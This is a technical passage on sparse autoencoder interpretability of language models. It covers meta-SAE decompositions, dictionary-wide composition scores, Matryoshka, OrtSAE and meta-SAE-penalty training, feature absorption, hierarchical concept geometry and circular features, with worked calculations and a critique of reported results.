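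Repeating the procedure doesn't solve the problem. At the same ratio, a meta-SAE trained on the 2,304 meta-latents would have about 108 latents. If each stage explained 55% of the variance and the losses multiplied, two stages would explain only 30% of the variance in the original directions. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask say they don't expect stacking meta-SAEs to produce ever more atomic units.

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask are also cautious about the idea of levels. "Einstein" is more specific than "man", and for some purposes it is the better unit. They borrow two accounts of concepts from philosophy. On the containment account, one concept is part of another, as "square" is part of "blue square". On the inferential account, two concepts are connected because thinking of one leads to the other. They have some sympathy with the containment account but take no firm position. If the inferential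 account is right, latents form a network of mutual associations with no bottom layer of atoms, and which ones to treat as parts is a matter of choice.

### The other 45%

"Einstein" is more than the combination of famous, German and scientist, since many people are all three, whereas "blue square" is only the combination of blue and square. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask use entailment to explain why the Einstein latent includes science, fame and Germany. Features for all three are probably active whenever the model processes Einstein's name, so the sparsest solution is for one latent to supply all of them. This would hold even if the model also had a dedicated direction for Einstein, in which case the decoder direction would be that direction plus everything that reliably accompanies it.

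Bussmann, Pearce and Leask suggest that the unexplained 45% of the variance could contain such dedicated directions or further decomposable structure. Relativity, for example, might be a part that was too rare to get a meta-latent. Some of the unexplained variance could also be noise from SAE training, with no meaning in the model.

Retraining the original SAE can distinguish noise from the other two. Suppose the explained portion of a latent's direction, with share $s$ of the squared length, is the same in both runs. If the two residuals have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the full directions have a cosine of

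$$c=s+(1-s)\,\rho .$$

With $s=0.55$, two runs whose residuals are pure noise would give directions with a cosine of 0.55. In Leask and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, which requires $\rho$ to be at least 1/3. At a cosine of 0.9, $\rho$ is 0.78. So for most latents with an average fit, a good part of the residual seems to be reproducible structure that the meta-SAE leaves out.

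Fitting the residual with more parts or a larger meta-SAE can help show whether it is a direction specific to Einstein or a sum of missing parts. If three or four more parts explain most of the residual and recur across runs, the original decomposition used too few parts. If the residual is reproducible and no short sum fits it better than chance, it would be a candidate for a direction specific to Einstein. "Einstein" would then combine a local code for the person with a compositional description.

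## Measuring and reducing composition across a whole dictionary

A decomposition like Einstein's describes one latent. Comparing SAE designs, or different settings of one design, takes a score for the whole dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in *Sparse but Wrong*, compute one from the decoder directions alone, by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{dec}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big| .$$

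This score is 1/4 for the nine coloured shapes, because half of the pairs share a part and have a cosine of 1/2. It is 0 for the six separate colours and forms. A real dictionary has too many latents to reach 0. Random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.029 for GPT-2 Small and 0.017 for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

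### Mixing from a wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the score, $c_{dec}$, to look for the right L0. They generated artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with random correlations between them and 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned exactly these features and had the lowest $c_{dec}$. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained pieces of correlated features. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

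In a smaller experiment with five features, two were active on average, and the first correlated with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

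When L0 is too low, the SAE has to leave out features that are present, and it can reduce its error by mixing features in one latent. Suppose an SAE has one latent for blue and one for square, but only one of them may be active on each input. Blue occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with square on another 40%, always at strength 1. With separate latents, the SAE drops one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the blue latent to $0.83\,b+0.55\,s$ raises the error on blue alone from 0 to 0.31 but lowers the error on blue squares from 1 to 0.08, so the average falls to 0.15. The tilted latent has a cosine of 0.55 with the square latent, so $c_{dec}$ rises.

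Even a very small tilt $\varepsilon$ reduces the error. On inputs where the second feature is present but its latent is kept from firing, the gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the loss on all other inputs is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Their proof assumes an SAE without biases and requires only that the features sometimes occur together. In the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix, probably because a decoder bias can supply each feature's average contribution.

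This also undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE in the 50-feature experiment had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had 4.88, so the comparison would favour the wrong dictionary. If L0 starts too low, correcting it late in training does not fully fix the dictionary. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones.

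Nobody knows the true L0 for language models, so the evidence there is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. But on one Gemma layer, $c_{dec}$ was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using it alongside other tests, to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

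Most public SAEs, including the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, have an L0 below 100. If layer 8 of GPT-2 Small also needs a higher L0, some of the composition that meta-SAEs find there comes from the choice of L0. Training dictionaries that differ only in L0 and decomposing each one would show how much of the composition comes from that choice.

### What an average over all pairs misses

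The score is much less sensitive to the compositions that a meta-SAE looks for. If two latents each consist of four equal orthogonal parts and share one of them, their cosine similarity is only 0.25. Such pairs are also rare. Suppose each of 49,152 latents is a sum of four parts drawn at random from 2,304, in 768 dimensions. Two latents share a part with a probability of about $4\times4/2304$, or 0.7%. The shared parts raise $c_{dec}$ by only about 0.0015, from 0.029 to roughly 0.031, even though no latent is atomic.

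A component shared by all latents has a far larger effect on $c_{dec}$. If every direction has a cosine of 0.3 with their mean direction, $c_{dec}$ rises to about 0.09, even if no latent combines two concepts. The score works for choosing L0 because a low L0 mixes frequent features into latents throughout the dictionary, which affects a large share of the pairs of latents.

With squares in place of absolute values, the limitation is exact. The average over all pairs is the reciprocal of the dictionary's effective number of dimensions, the $n_{\text{eff}}$ from the chance baseline, computed here without subtracting the mean:

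$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(d_i,d_j)=\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}},$$

where the sum includes each direction paired with itself. This score therefore measures only how evenly the dictionary fills the space. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared inner products of all pairs to an SAE's loss. For directions of length one, this penalty favours an even spread, which a dictionary of composites can also have.

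A more sensitive score takes the highest cosine between each latent and any other latent, then averages over the dictionary:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j).$$

In the example with 2,304 parts, about half of the latents share two parts with another latent, so they have a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.5. Random directions would have a nearest neighbour at about 0.15. The nearest-neighbour cosine detects the composition, but it also rises with feature splitting, since the seven weekday latents are close to each other whether or not they are sums. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adds that latents which tile a single low-dimensional set of activations would also have close neighbours. The cosine expected by chance grows with dictionary size, so the score can only be compared between dictionaries of the same size.

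### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE changes the training so that combinations save less. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and make the SAE reconstruct each activation several times, with the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\big\|x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\big\|^2 ,$$

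where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents (the full loss has an extra term that revives inactive latents).

Suppose "blue" and "square" are in the first group and "blue square" is in the last. An ordinary SAE can activate fewer latents by using "blue square" alone on blue squares, but the four smaller reconstructions of a Matryoshka SAE can't use that latent. If "blue" and "square" switch off, the error of each of those four reconstructions rises by 2. The loss is lower if both stay on, and then adding "blue square" doesn't improve the reconstruction.

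The same mechanism protects general latents from absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on inputs that a more specific latent covers. In a 300-latent SAE trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words that activated on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and still learned one for "Lily". On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

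The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations, against 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Nesting protects parts from merging only if they come in an earlier group than their combination, so two rare parts that are both in the last group can still merge. The first group is itself a small dictionary, and small dictionaries tend to merge correlated features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

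### A penalty on close neighbours

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, keep the ordinary architecture and penalise the nearest-neighbour cosine directly. Comparing all pairs of 65,536 latents at every step would be expensive, so the method works in chunks:

1. At each training step, divide the latents at random into eight chunks of 8,192.
2. Within each chunk, find the highest cosine between each latent and any other.
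3. Square these values, average them, and add the result to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

Any two latents fall in the same chunk in one step out of eight, or roughly 30,000 times over the approximately 244,000 steps of training. When the penalty was computed only every fifth step, training took 11% longer than for BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues measured a 15% increase for Matryoshka SAEs, much less than the 50% that Bussmann and colleagues report.

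On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, the designs compare as follows:

| SAE type | Explained variance of activations | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Explained by meta-SAE | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 78.4% | 0.549 | 52.7% | 0.371 |
| BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 49.0% | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 34.9% | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 34.0% | 0.095 |

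OrtSAE's average cosine is close to the value of about 0.09 expected of random directions, and its reconstruction is only 0.7 points worse than BatchTopK's. With one meta-latent for every four latents, a meta-SAE can explain up to 25% by copying alone. The share explained beyond that falls from 24 points for BatchTopK to 9 for OrtSAE. The effect varies by layer, and on layer 12 OrtSAE lowered the share the meta-SAE explained by only 6 points.

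The two measures of composition can rank SAEs differently. On Llama-3-8B, the ReLU SAE had much closer neighbours than BatchTopK (0.517 against 0.327), but the meta-SAE explained less of the ReLU SAE's dictionary (41.3% against 46.1%). At least one of the two measures must therefore be affected by something other than composition.

### Penalising latents that a meta-SAE can reconstruct

OrtSAE penalises a latent for being close to one other latent, but a sum of many parts can be far from all of them. Levinson instead penalises the main SAE for every decoder direction that a meta-SAE reconstructs well. If $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$, the penalty and the loss are

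$$p_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{SAE}+\lambda_2\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i .$$

The weight $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it falls as the reconstruction gets worse. For a unit-length direction and $\sigma^2=1$, the unweighted penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.64 for one that explains 55%, and 0.37 for one that explains nothing. With $\sigma^2=0.3$, the last two values are 0.22 and 0.04, so the penalty mainly affects latents that the meta-SAE reconstructs almost completely. With $\sigma^2=3$, it affects all latents about equally.

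Training alternates between two phases. For ten steps, the main SAE trains on activations while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty moves each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. For the next five steps, the meta-SAE trains on the new decoder directions. The penalty would push "blue square" away from a mixture of "blue" and "square", but only the reconstruction error would train the main SAE to learn separate latents for blue and for square.

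Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64 on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, a bigger version of GPT-2, with 100 million tokens each. The main score is not a cosine but the co-occurrence of latents. For each pair, the coefficient $\varphi$ is the correlation between "latent $i$ is active" and "latent $j$ is active" across tokens, and the score is the average of $|\varphi|$ over about 209 million pairs. This table gives the change in co-occurrence relative to an SAE trained alone, with the change in reconstruction error in brackets:

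| | $\sigma^2=0.3$ | $\sigma^2=1$ | $\sigma^2=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2=0.1$ | −1.9% (+2.0%) | −3.8% (+3.5%) | −3.5% (+1.8%) |
| $\lambda_2=0.3$ | −1.5% (+5.5%) | −7.5% (+9.3%) | −4.4% (+5.7%) |
| $\lambda_2=1$ | +3.8% (+13.1%) | +2.8% (+19.6%) | +2.6% (+13.5%) |

Levinson selected the setting with 7.5% lower co-occurrence. Replacing the language model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions raises the model's loss by 3.1%, about a quarter more than the 2.5% increase from the SAE trained alone.

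Interpretability scores improved slightly. A judge model used a description of each latent to distinguish a real example from one whose most active tokens had been replaced with random ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, a relative increase of 7.6%. When Levinson matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other SAE, the latent from the jointly trained SAE scored higher in 51.6% of pairs.

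The results on Gemma 2 9B are weaker. Levinson calls them directional because the SAEs had not fully converged and the co-occurrence scan was small. Changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed, and only one of the six settings clearly improved interpretability, by 8.6% on about 1,000 latents. That setting also did best on GPT-2 large, which is mildly encouraging.

### How much of the 7.5% is real

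Levinson's claim that the effect "scales monotonically" with $\lambda_2$, which would support the penalty as its cause, doesn't match the grid. At the highest strength, co-occurrence rises for all three values of $\sigma^2$, and at $\sigma^2=0.3$ the reduction already shrinks between the first two strengths. Levinson suggests elsewhere that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even where their shared geometry is real. That may be right, but it implies that the reduction peaks at some strength instead of growing steadily with $\lambda_2$.

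The baseline is a bigger problem, because the 7.5% reduction is relative to a single SAE with an average $|\varphi|$ of 0.00227, which puts the selected joint SAE at 0.00210. Levinson also trained four independent SAEs without the penalty, and they averaged 0.00215, with a variation of only 0.00001 between runs. The reduction relative to that average is 2.3%. Every other setting in the grid is above 0.00215, so by this comparison only the best of the nine settings improves on ordinary training.

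It is unclear which baseline is right. Levinson's control runs without the penalty resembled the single SAE, which supports the higher figure, but this leaves unexplained why four other runs scored 5% lower. Levinson's significance test doesn't settle the question, because it treats 209 million pairs as independent observations when they all come from one joint SAE and one baseline. Several joint runs at the selected setting, scored in the same way as the four solo runs, would settle it.

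Even a real reduction in co-occurrence wouldn't necessarily mean less composition. Suppose each input contains exactly one of the nine coloured shapes, all equally often. If a dictionary has one latent for each combination, no two are ever active together, and every pair has a $\varphi$ of −1/8, so the average $|\varphi|$ is 0.125. If it instead has three colour latents and three form latents, each colour is independent of each form, which gives a $\varphi$ of 0, but two colours exclude each other and have a $\varphi$ of −1/2, as do two forms. The average $|\varphi|$ over all 15 pairs is 0.2. The atomic dictionary scores worse on co-occurrence, although its pairwise cosine is 0. Levinson acknowledges that splitting a latent can raise or lower co-occurrence, but expects many slight correlations between blended latents to dominate the average.

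The case studies also involve a different kind of latent, one that responds to any of several senses of a word. In the ordinary SAE, one latent covered both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training gave each sense its own latent. On Gemma, a "cookies" latent for both baking and web browsers split in the same way. A "blue square" latent responds to blue and square together, so separating word senses isn't evidence that the method separates conjunctions into their parts. The new latents aren't always easier to interpret. The original "too" latent had an interpretability score of 0.727, and the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

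### Atomic latents or directions pushed apart

Penalizing similar decoder directions makes them less similar, but this is progress towards atomic latents only if the new directions also match what the model uses separately.

If the seven weekday directions have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5, OrtSAE can lower its penalty by learning a "weekday" latent and seven latents for what distinguishes each day. This is the right description if the model also uses the weekday direction without any particular day. But if the model has only seven dedicated directions that are similar because they have similar effects, the penalty still favours the same eight latents, and the SAE would describe a local code as a compositional one.

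Korznikov and colleagues' examples are ambiguous in this way. A BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" is close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for royal titles in general and one active only on "Queen". Similarly, a latent for "jaw" decomposes into latents for the mouth, the token "aw", and "jaw" itself. The general parts are plausible, but each decomposition still includes a latent dedicated to the original word. The researchers chose examples in which OrtSAE directions reproduce the original with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a typical latent may decompose less well.

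They also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents have a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in the BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents are similarly unmatched in OrtSAE's. They interpret the unmatched OrtSAE latents as newly discovered features, but some could be familiar features whose directions the penalty has moved.

Tests that don't depend on the geometry give modest support. One measures whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it predicts professions. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE scored 0.322 and BatchTopK 0.308. Matryoshka scored 0.385, although its nearest-neighbour cosine was slightly higher than OrtSAE's. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city, without changing the others. All three designs did about equally well on it, even though atomic latents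 should help with this kind of edit.

Full orthogonality may be the wrong target. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds matching pursuit into an SAE's encoder. The resulting features are nearly orthogonal across levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level, as features for the days of the week might. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* predicts that if atomic features exist, SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing set of stable ones, and it reports this pattern in two large embedding models. This test does not use the angle between latents.

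Artificial data could test the penalties. If the true features include seven directions with a pairwise cosine of 0.5, and the data never contain their common component alone, a good method should return those seven. If OrtSAE or Levinson's method returned a "weekday" latent instead, it would have lowered the score by failing to recover the true features.

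## Other reasons a decoder direction can look like a sum

A decoder direction can lie between two others because the SAE has merged two features that also occur separately, as when a "blue square" latent lies between "blue" and "square". It can also lie there for other reasons, and matching pursuit or a meta-SAE will still find parts for it. Setting L0 too low mixes features throughout a dictionary, and a shared mean direction or uneven covariance improves every fit. The causes below affect particular latents, so a chance baseline for the whole dictionary doesn't correct for them.

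### Absorption

Absorption can occur when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies starting with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied the effect with artificial activations in 50 dimensions, built from four orthogonal features of strength 1. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 1 now had the sum of both features as its decoder direction, and the latent for feature 0 no longer responded when feature 1 was present. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct.

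Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let $p$ be the direction of the general feature (the parent) and $q$ the direction of the specific one (the child). Give the two latents the encoder weights $p-\delta q$ and $q$, and the decoder vectors $p$ and $q+\delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. On an input that contains both features, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$:

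$$(1-\delta)\,p+(q+\delta p)=p+q .$$

The L1 penalty on that input falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The proof allows the second decoder vector to have length greater than 1. If its length stays at 1, the child latent's activation has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the L1 penalty becomes $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The penalty still falls as $\delta$ rises to 1, but only to 1.41.

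At full absorption the child latent's direction is $(p+q)/\sqrt2$, with a cosine of 0.71 to both $p$ and $q$. These are the same numbers as for "blue square", although feature 1 is atomic in this simulation.

Absorption can also be partial, as it was in two variations, one where the parent's strength varied from input to input and one where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The cosines can be calculated from the activations that Chanin and colleagues report. For example, when both features had strength 1 in the first variation, the child latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent latent 0.22. The child latent therefore supplied the other 0.78 of the parent, so its cosine with the parent feature was $0.78/1.27=0.61$.

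| Artificial data | Cosine of child latent with parent | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Child only with parent, fixed strengths | 0.71 | 50% |
| Child only with parent, parent's strength varies | 0.61 | 38% |
| Child without parent 5% of the time | 0.31 | 10% |

In language models, the absorbed component can be much smaller. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S latent's cosine. But on "short", the "short" latent is about five times as active as the main S latent usually is, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but removing it had no significant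 effect when the probe's direction was first projected out of it.

If all of the "short" latent's overlap with the probe comes from the direction of the S latent, its cosine with that direction is about 0.2. The absorbed feature then accounts for only 4% of the decoder direction's squared length, even though the model's spelling depends on it, so a single absorbed feature is easy to miss in a decomposition. But the word "short" has many other properties, such as being an English adjective, and ten absorbed features at 4% each would account for 40% of the squared length. Chanin and colleagues think the latent has probably absorbed other concepts related to the word.

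They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their absorption rate is the fraction of words correctly classified by the probe for which none of the letter's own latents activate and one other latent, which overlaps somewhat with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This rate is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together.

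One can distinguish absorption from a conjunction by removing the parent's component from the decoder direction and checking whether the remainder recurs in other latents. For the conjunction "blue square", removing blue leaves the square direction, which has a cosine of 0.71 with "red square" and "green square". For an absorbing latent, removing $p$ leaves $q$, which should match other latents no better than chance if near-duplicates, such as a second latent for "SHORT", are excluded.

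If a latent has absorbed several parents, the remainder after removing one still contains the others, so the removal has to continue until nothing in the remainder recurs. A conjunction then has almost nothing left. If a sizeable remainder is left and it reappears when the SAE is retrained, the latent probably has a feature of its own.

Comparing a latent's encoder with its decoder can also help distinguish absorption from composition. In the simulation, the absorbing latent's encoder responds only to $q$, because $p is always present when $q$ is. A "blue square" latent must detect both blue and square, so its idealised encoder, as described earlier, points the same way as its decoder. The cosine between encoder and decoder is 0.71 for the absorbing latent and 1 for the "blue square" latent. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such an asymmetry to detect absorption, but caution that it can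 have other causes. Checking whether the general latent is inactive doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the separate "blue" and "square" latents are also inactive when a "blue square" latent fires in their place.

### Parent plus difference in the model itself

The model may itself represent a specific concept as a general one plus a difference. The main evidence comes from the last step of a language model, which takes the inner product of the final activation with each token's unembedding vector. The larger the inner product, the more likely the model is to output that token.

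Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define concept vectors by their effect on these probabilities. Adding the "animal" vector $a$ to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. This requires every animal word to have the same inner product with $a$, or some animals would gain on others. From such conditions they prove that the "mammal" vector $m$ satisfies

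$$m=a+(m-a),\qquad \langle a,\,m-a\rangle=0 .$$

The child is its parent plus a difference orthogonal to the parent. If the parent and the difference have the same length, the child has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent. Two siblings whose differences are orthogonal to each other, such as "mammal" and "bird", then have a cosine of 0.5. "Blue square" and "blue circle" also have a cosine of 0.5.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% had projections onto the vector close to the predicted value, while random words had projections near zero. Adding the vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only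 −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the scores of individual pairs did change. The calculation uses only the unembedding vectors and doesn't depend on context, so it measures the same geometry again and doesn't separately test behaviour.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Park replied with two controls. Replacing the parent with a random category gave cosines far from zero. Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning, preserved the orthogonality only when the child's words were a subset of the parent's.

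The random-parent control doesn't rule out an effect of overlapping word lists. In a simplified case, suppose the parent vector is the average of $n$ unrelated word vectors of length one, and the child vector is the average of some of the same words. Their inner product is $1/n$, which is also the parent's squared length, so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent whatever the words mean. If the parent is random instead, its inner product with the child is about 0, and the cosine between the parent and the difference is about −0.71 when parent and child are equally long.

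The more informative control draws 70% of the words independently for each category, so the child's sample is no longer a subset of the parent's. In the simplified version, the cosine for shuffled words becomes about −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent. Park and colleagues report cosines of around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and near zero for the original vectors. The orthogonality in the model therefore isn't just a result of overlapping word lists.

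SAE decoder directions can't show this kind of orthogonality. They all have length one, so any comparison has to start by projecting one direction onto another, which always leaves an orthogonal remainder. Park and colleagues stress that their theorem requires vectors with a magnitude. For a dictionary, the theorem predicts only that children have sizeable cosines with their parents and siblings.

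Even that prediction is uncertain at the layers where researchers train most SAEs. Park and colleagues' result concerns the final layer, after a transformation that equalises the variance of the unembeddings in all directions. Such a transformation preserves sums but changes angles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", treated as a kind of baseball player.

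The geometry may also come from word statistics alone. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. From this they derive the directions along which the word vectors vary most. The first direction reflects only a word's level in the hierarchy, the second separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find this pattern in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns one vector per word.

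For their tree of organisms, the inner product of two words falls off as $e^{-1.235\,t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps between them in the tree. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart and have a cosine of 0.29, while "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart and have a cosine of $0.29^2$, or 0.08. Removing the "animal" component from both "bird" and "fish" leaves two exactly orthogonal vectors. In this model, siblings share only their parent, which is also the pattern for an absorbed parent.

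*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this structure into the SAE. Each general latent has a small SAE with 16 or 64 specific latents in a space of four or eight dimensions. At most one specific latent is active at a time, and only when the general latent is active. The activation for "corgi" is then the "dog" direction plus a direction for "corgi, given dog". On layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, this SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE and had less absorption. A general latent for marriage had specific latents for divorce and engagement.

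The better reconstruction doesn't show that the model builds concepts this way, since the small SAEs add parameters and the architecture forces every specific latent into this form. Muchane and colleagues acknowledge that "it is not clear how to empirically measure compositionality".

A parent plus a difference counts as composition only if the model also uses each part without the other. The model uses "dog" without "corgi", for greyhounds and poodles, but "corgi, given dog" never occurs without "dog". So the "corgi" direction contains "dog" but isn't built from two independent features.

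The answer changes if the same difference occurs under other parents. If "puppy" is "dog" plus a difference, and "kitten" is "cat" plus the same difference, then that difference probably represents "young", and "puppy" is a real composite. If the "dog", "cat" and "young" directions are equal in length and at right angles to each other, "puppy" and "kitten" would have a cosine of 0.5. "Corgi" and "Siamese" would have a cosine near 0, or somewhat higher if dogs and cats share an "animal" component. Muchane and colleagues' SAE would learn "young" twice, once under each parent, so one would have to compare specific latents across parents to find the repetition.

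A conjunction such as "blue square" is therefore a child with two or more parents and no remainder.

Absorption and this geometry usually occur together. If activations on corgi inputs contain "dog" plus a corgi-specific direction, an SAE can use fewer active latents by absorbing "dog" into its "corgi" latent. Retraining with a higher L0 or with nested dictionaries shows how much of the overlap comes from the SAE. If the cosine between the "corgi" and "dog" latents falls, the original SAE had merged the two, though the activations contain the "dog" component either way.

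### One latent for several senses

A latent can also respond to either of two things, like Levinson's "cookies" latent for both baking and web browsers. Its direction lies between the directions of the two senses, even though the senses need not occur together.

This usually happens only when the senses share something. Suppose two senses have orthogonal unit directions, occur equally often and never occur together. If a single latent has to reconstruct both, every direction between them gives the same average squared error, 0.5. If one sense is more common, the best direction is that sense's own. So reconstruction error doesn't favor a direction in the middle.

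Two senses of one word, however, probably share a direction for the word itself. Let $w$ be that direction, let $e$ and $h$ be directions for the edible and the browser sense, and let all three be orthogonal with length one. The activations are then $w+e$ and $w+h$, which are 60 degrees apart. When the senses are equally common, the best single direction is halfway between them:

$$d=\frac{2w+e+h}{\sqrt6}=0.577\left(\frac{w+e}{\sqrt2}+\frac{w+h}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

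If the candidate dictionaries have a latent for each sense, the decomposition is exact, with two positive weights, even though no input contains both senses.

The activations distinguish this case from a conjunction, because a conjunction's parts are present together on the inputs that activate the latent, whereas here they alternate. Checking whether the part latents are active doesn't reliably separate the cases, because those latents may switch off when the combined latent is on. Taking separate inner products with the parts can also mislead. On an input with the edible sense, the activation's inner product is 1.41 with that sense's direction and 0.71 with the browser sense's, because both directions contain $w$. Fitting both strengths to the activation together gives the correct values, 1.41 and 0.

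Counting how often both fitted strengths are well above zero is better than computing their correlation. Suppose a "blue square" latent is active when the strengths of blue and square add up to more than 1. Any input that activates it with weak blue must have strong square, so the two strengths can be negatively correlated among these inputs even if they are independent in the full dataset.

Every broad latent is an alternation in this sense. In the earlier "weekday" example, where the day directions have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, any four of the seven days explain 91% of the general latent's direction. The days are examples of a weekday, and usually only one is present at a time, so a decomposition into Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Sunday would not mean that "weekday" is a composite of those four days.

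Real dictionaries contain such families. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words that start with a lower-case "l" and words that start with a capital "L". A classifier that used both detected the letter clearly better than one that used either alone. In a smaller dictionary, a single "starts with L" latent would probably lie between these two directions, so it could look like their sum even though no word starts with both. This error is most likely when the candidates come from a larger dictionary than the latent being decomposed, which is another reason to take candidates from a smaller one.

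### Features on a circle

Models represent some ordered sets of features as curves. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles. A dictionary can have a latent for each day or month on such a circle, and each latent's decoder direction is then a sum of its neighbours' directions.

Place the twelve months 30 degrees apart on a circle around the origin, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and March at 60. The sum of January and March points at 30 degrees and has length $2\cos30^\circ=1.73$, so

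$$d_{\text{Feb}}=0.577\,(d_{\text{Jan}}+d_{\text{Mar}}).$$

February's direction is exactly a weighted sum of January's and March's, with both weights positive, but February isn't composed of January and March. Neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, so a cut-off of 0.9 for near-duplicates doesn't exclude them. Neighbouring days of the week are about 51 degrees apart, and Tuesday's direction is 0.80 times the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's.

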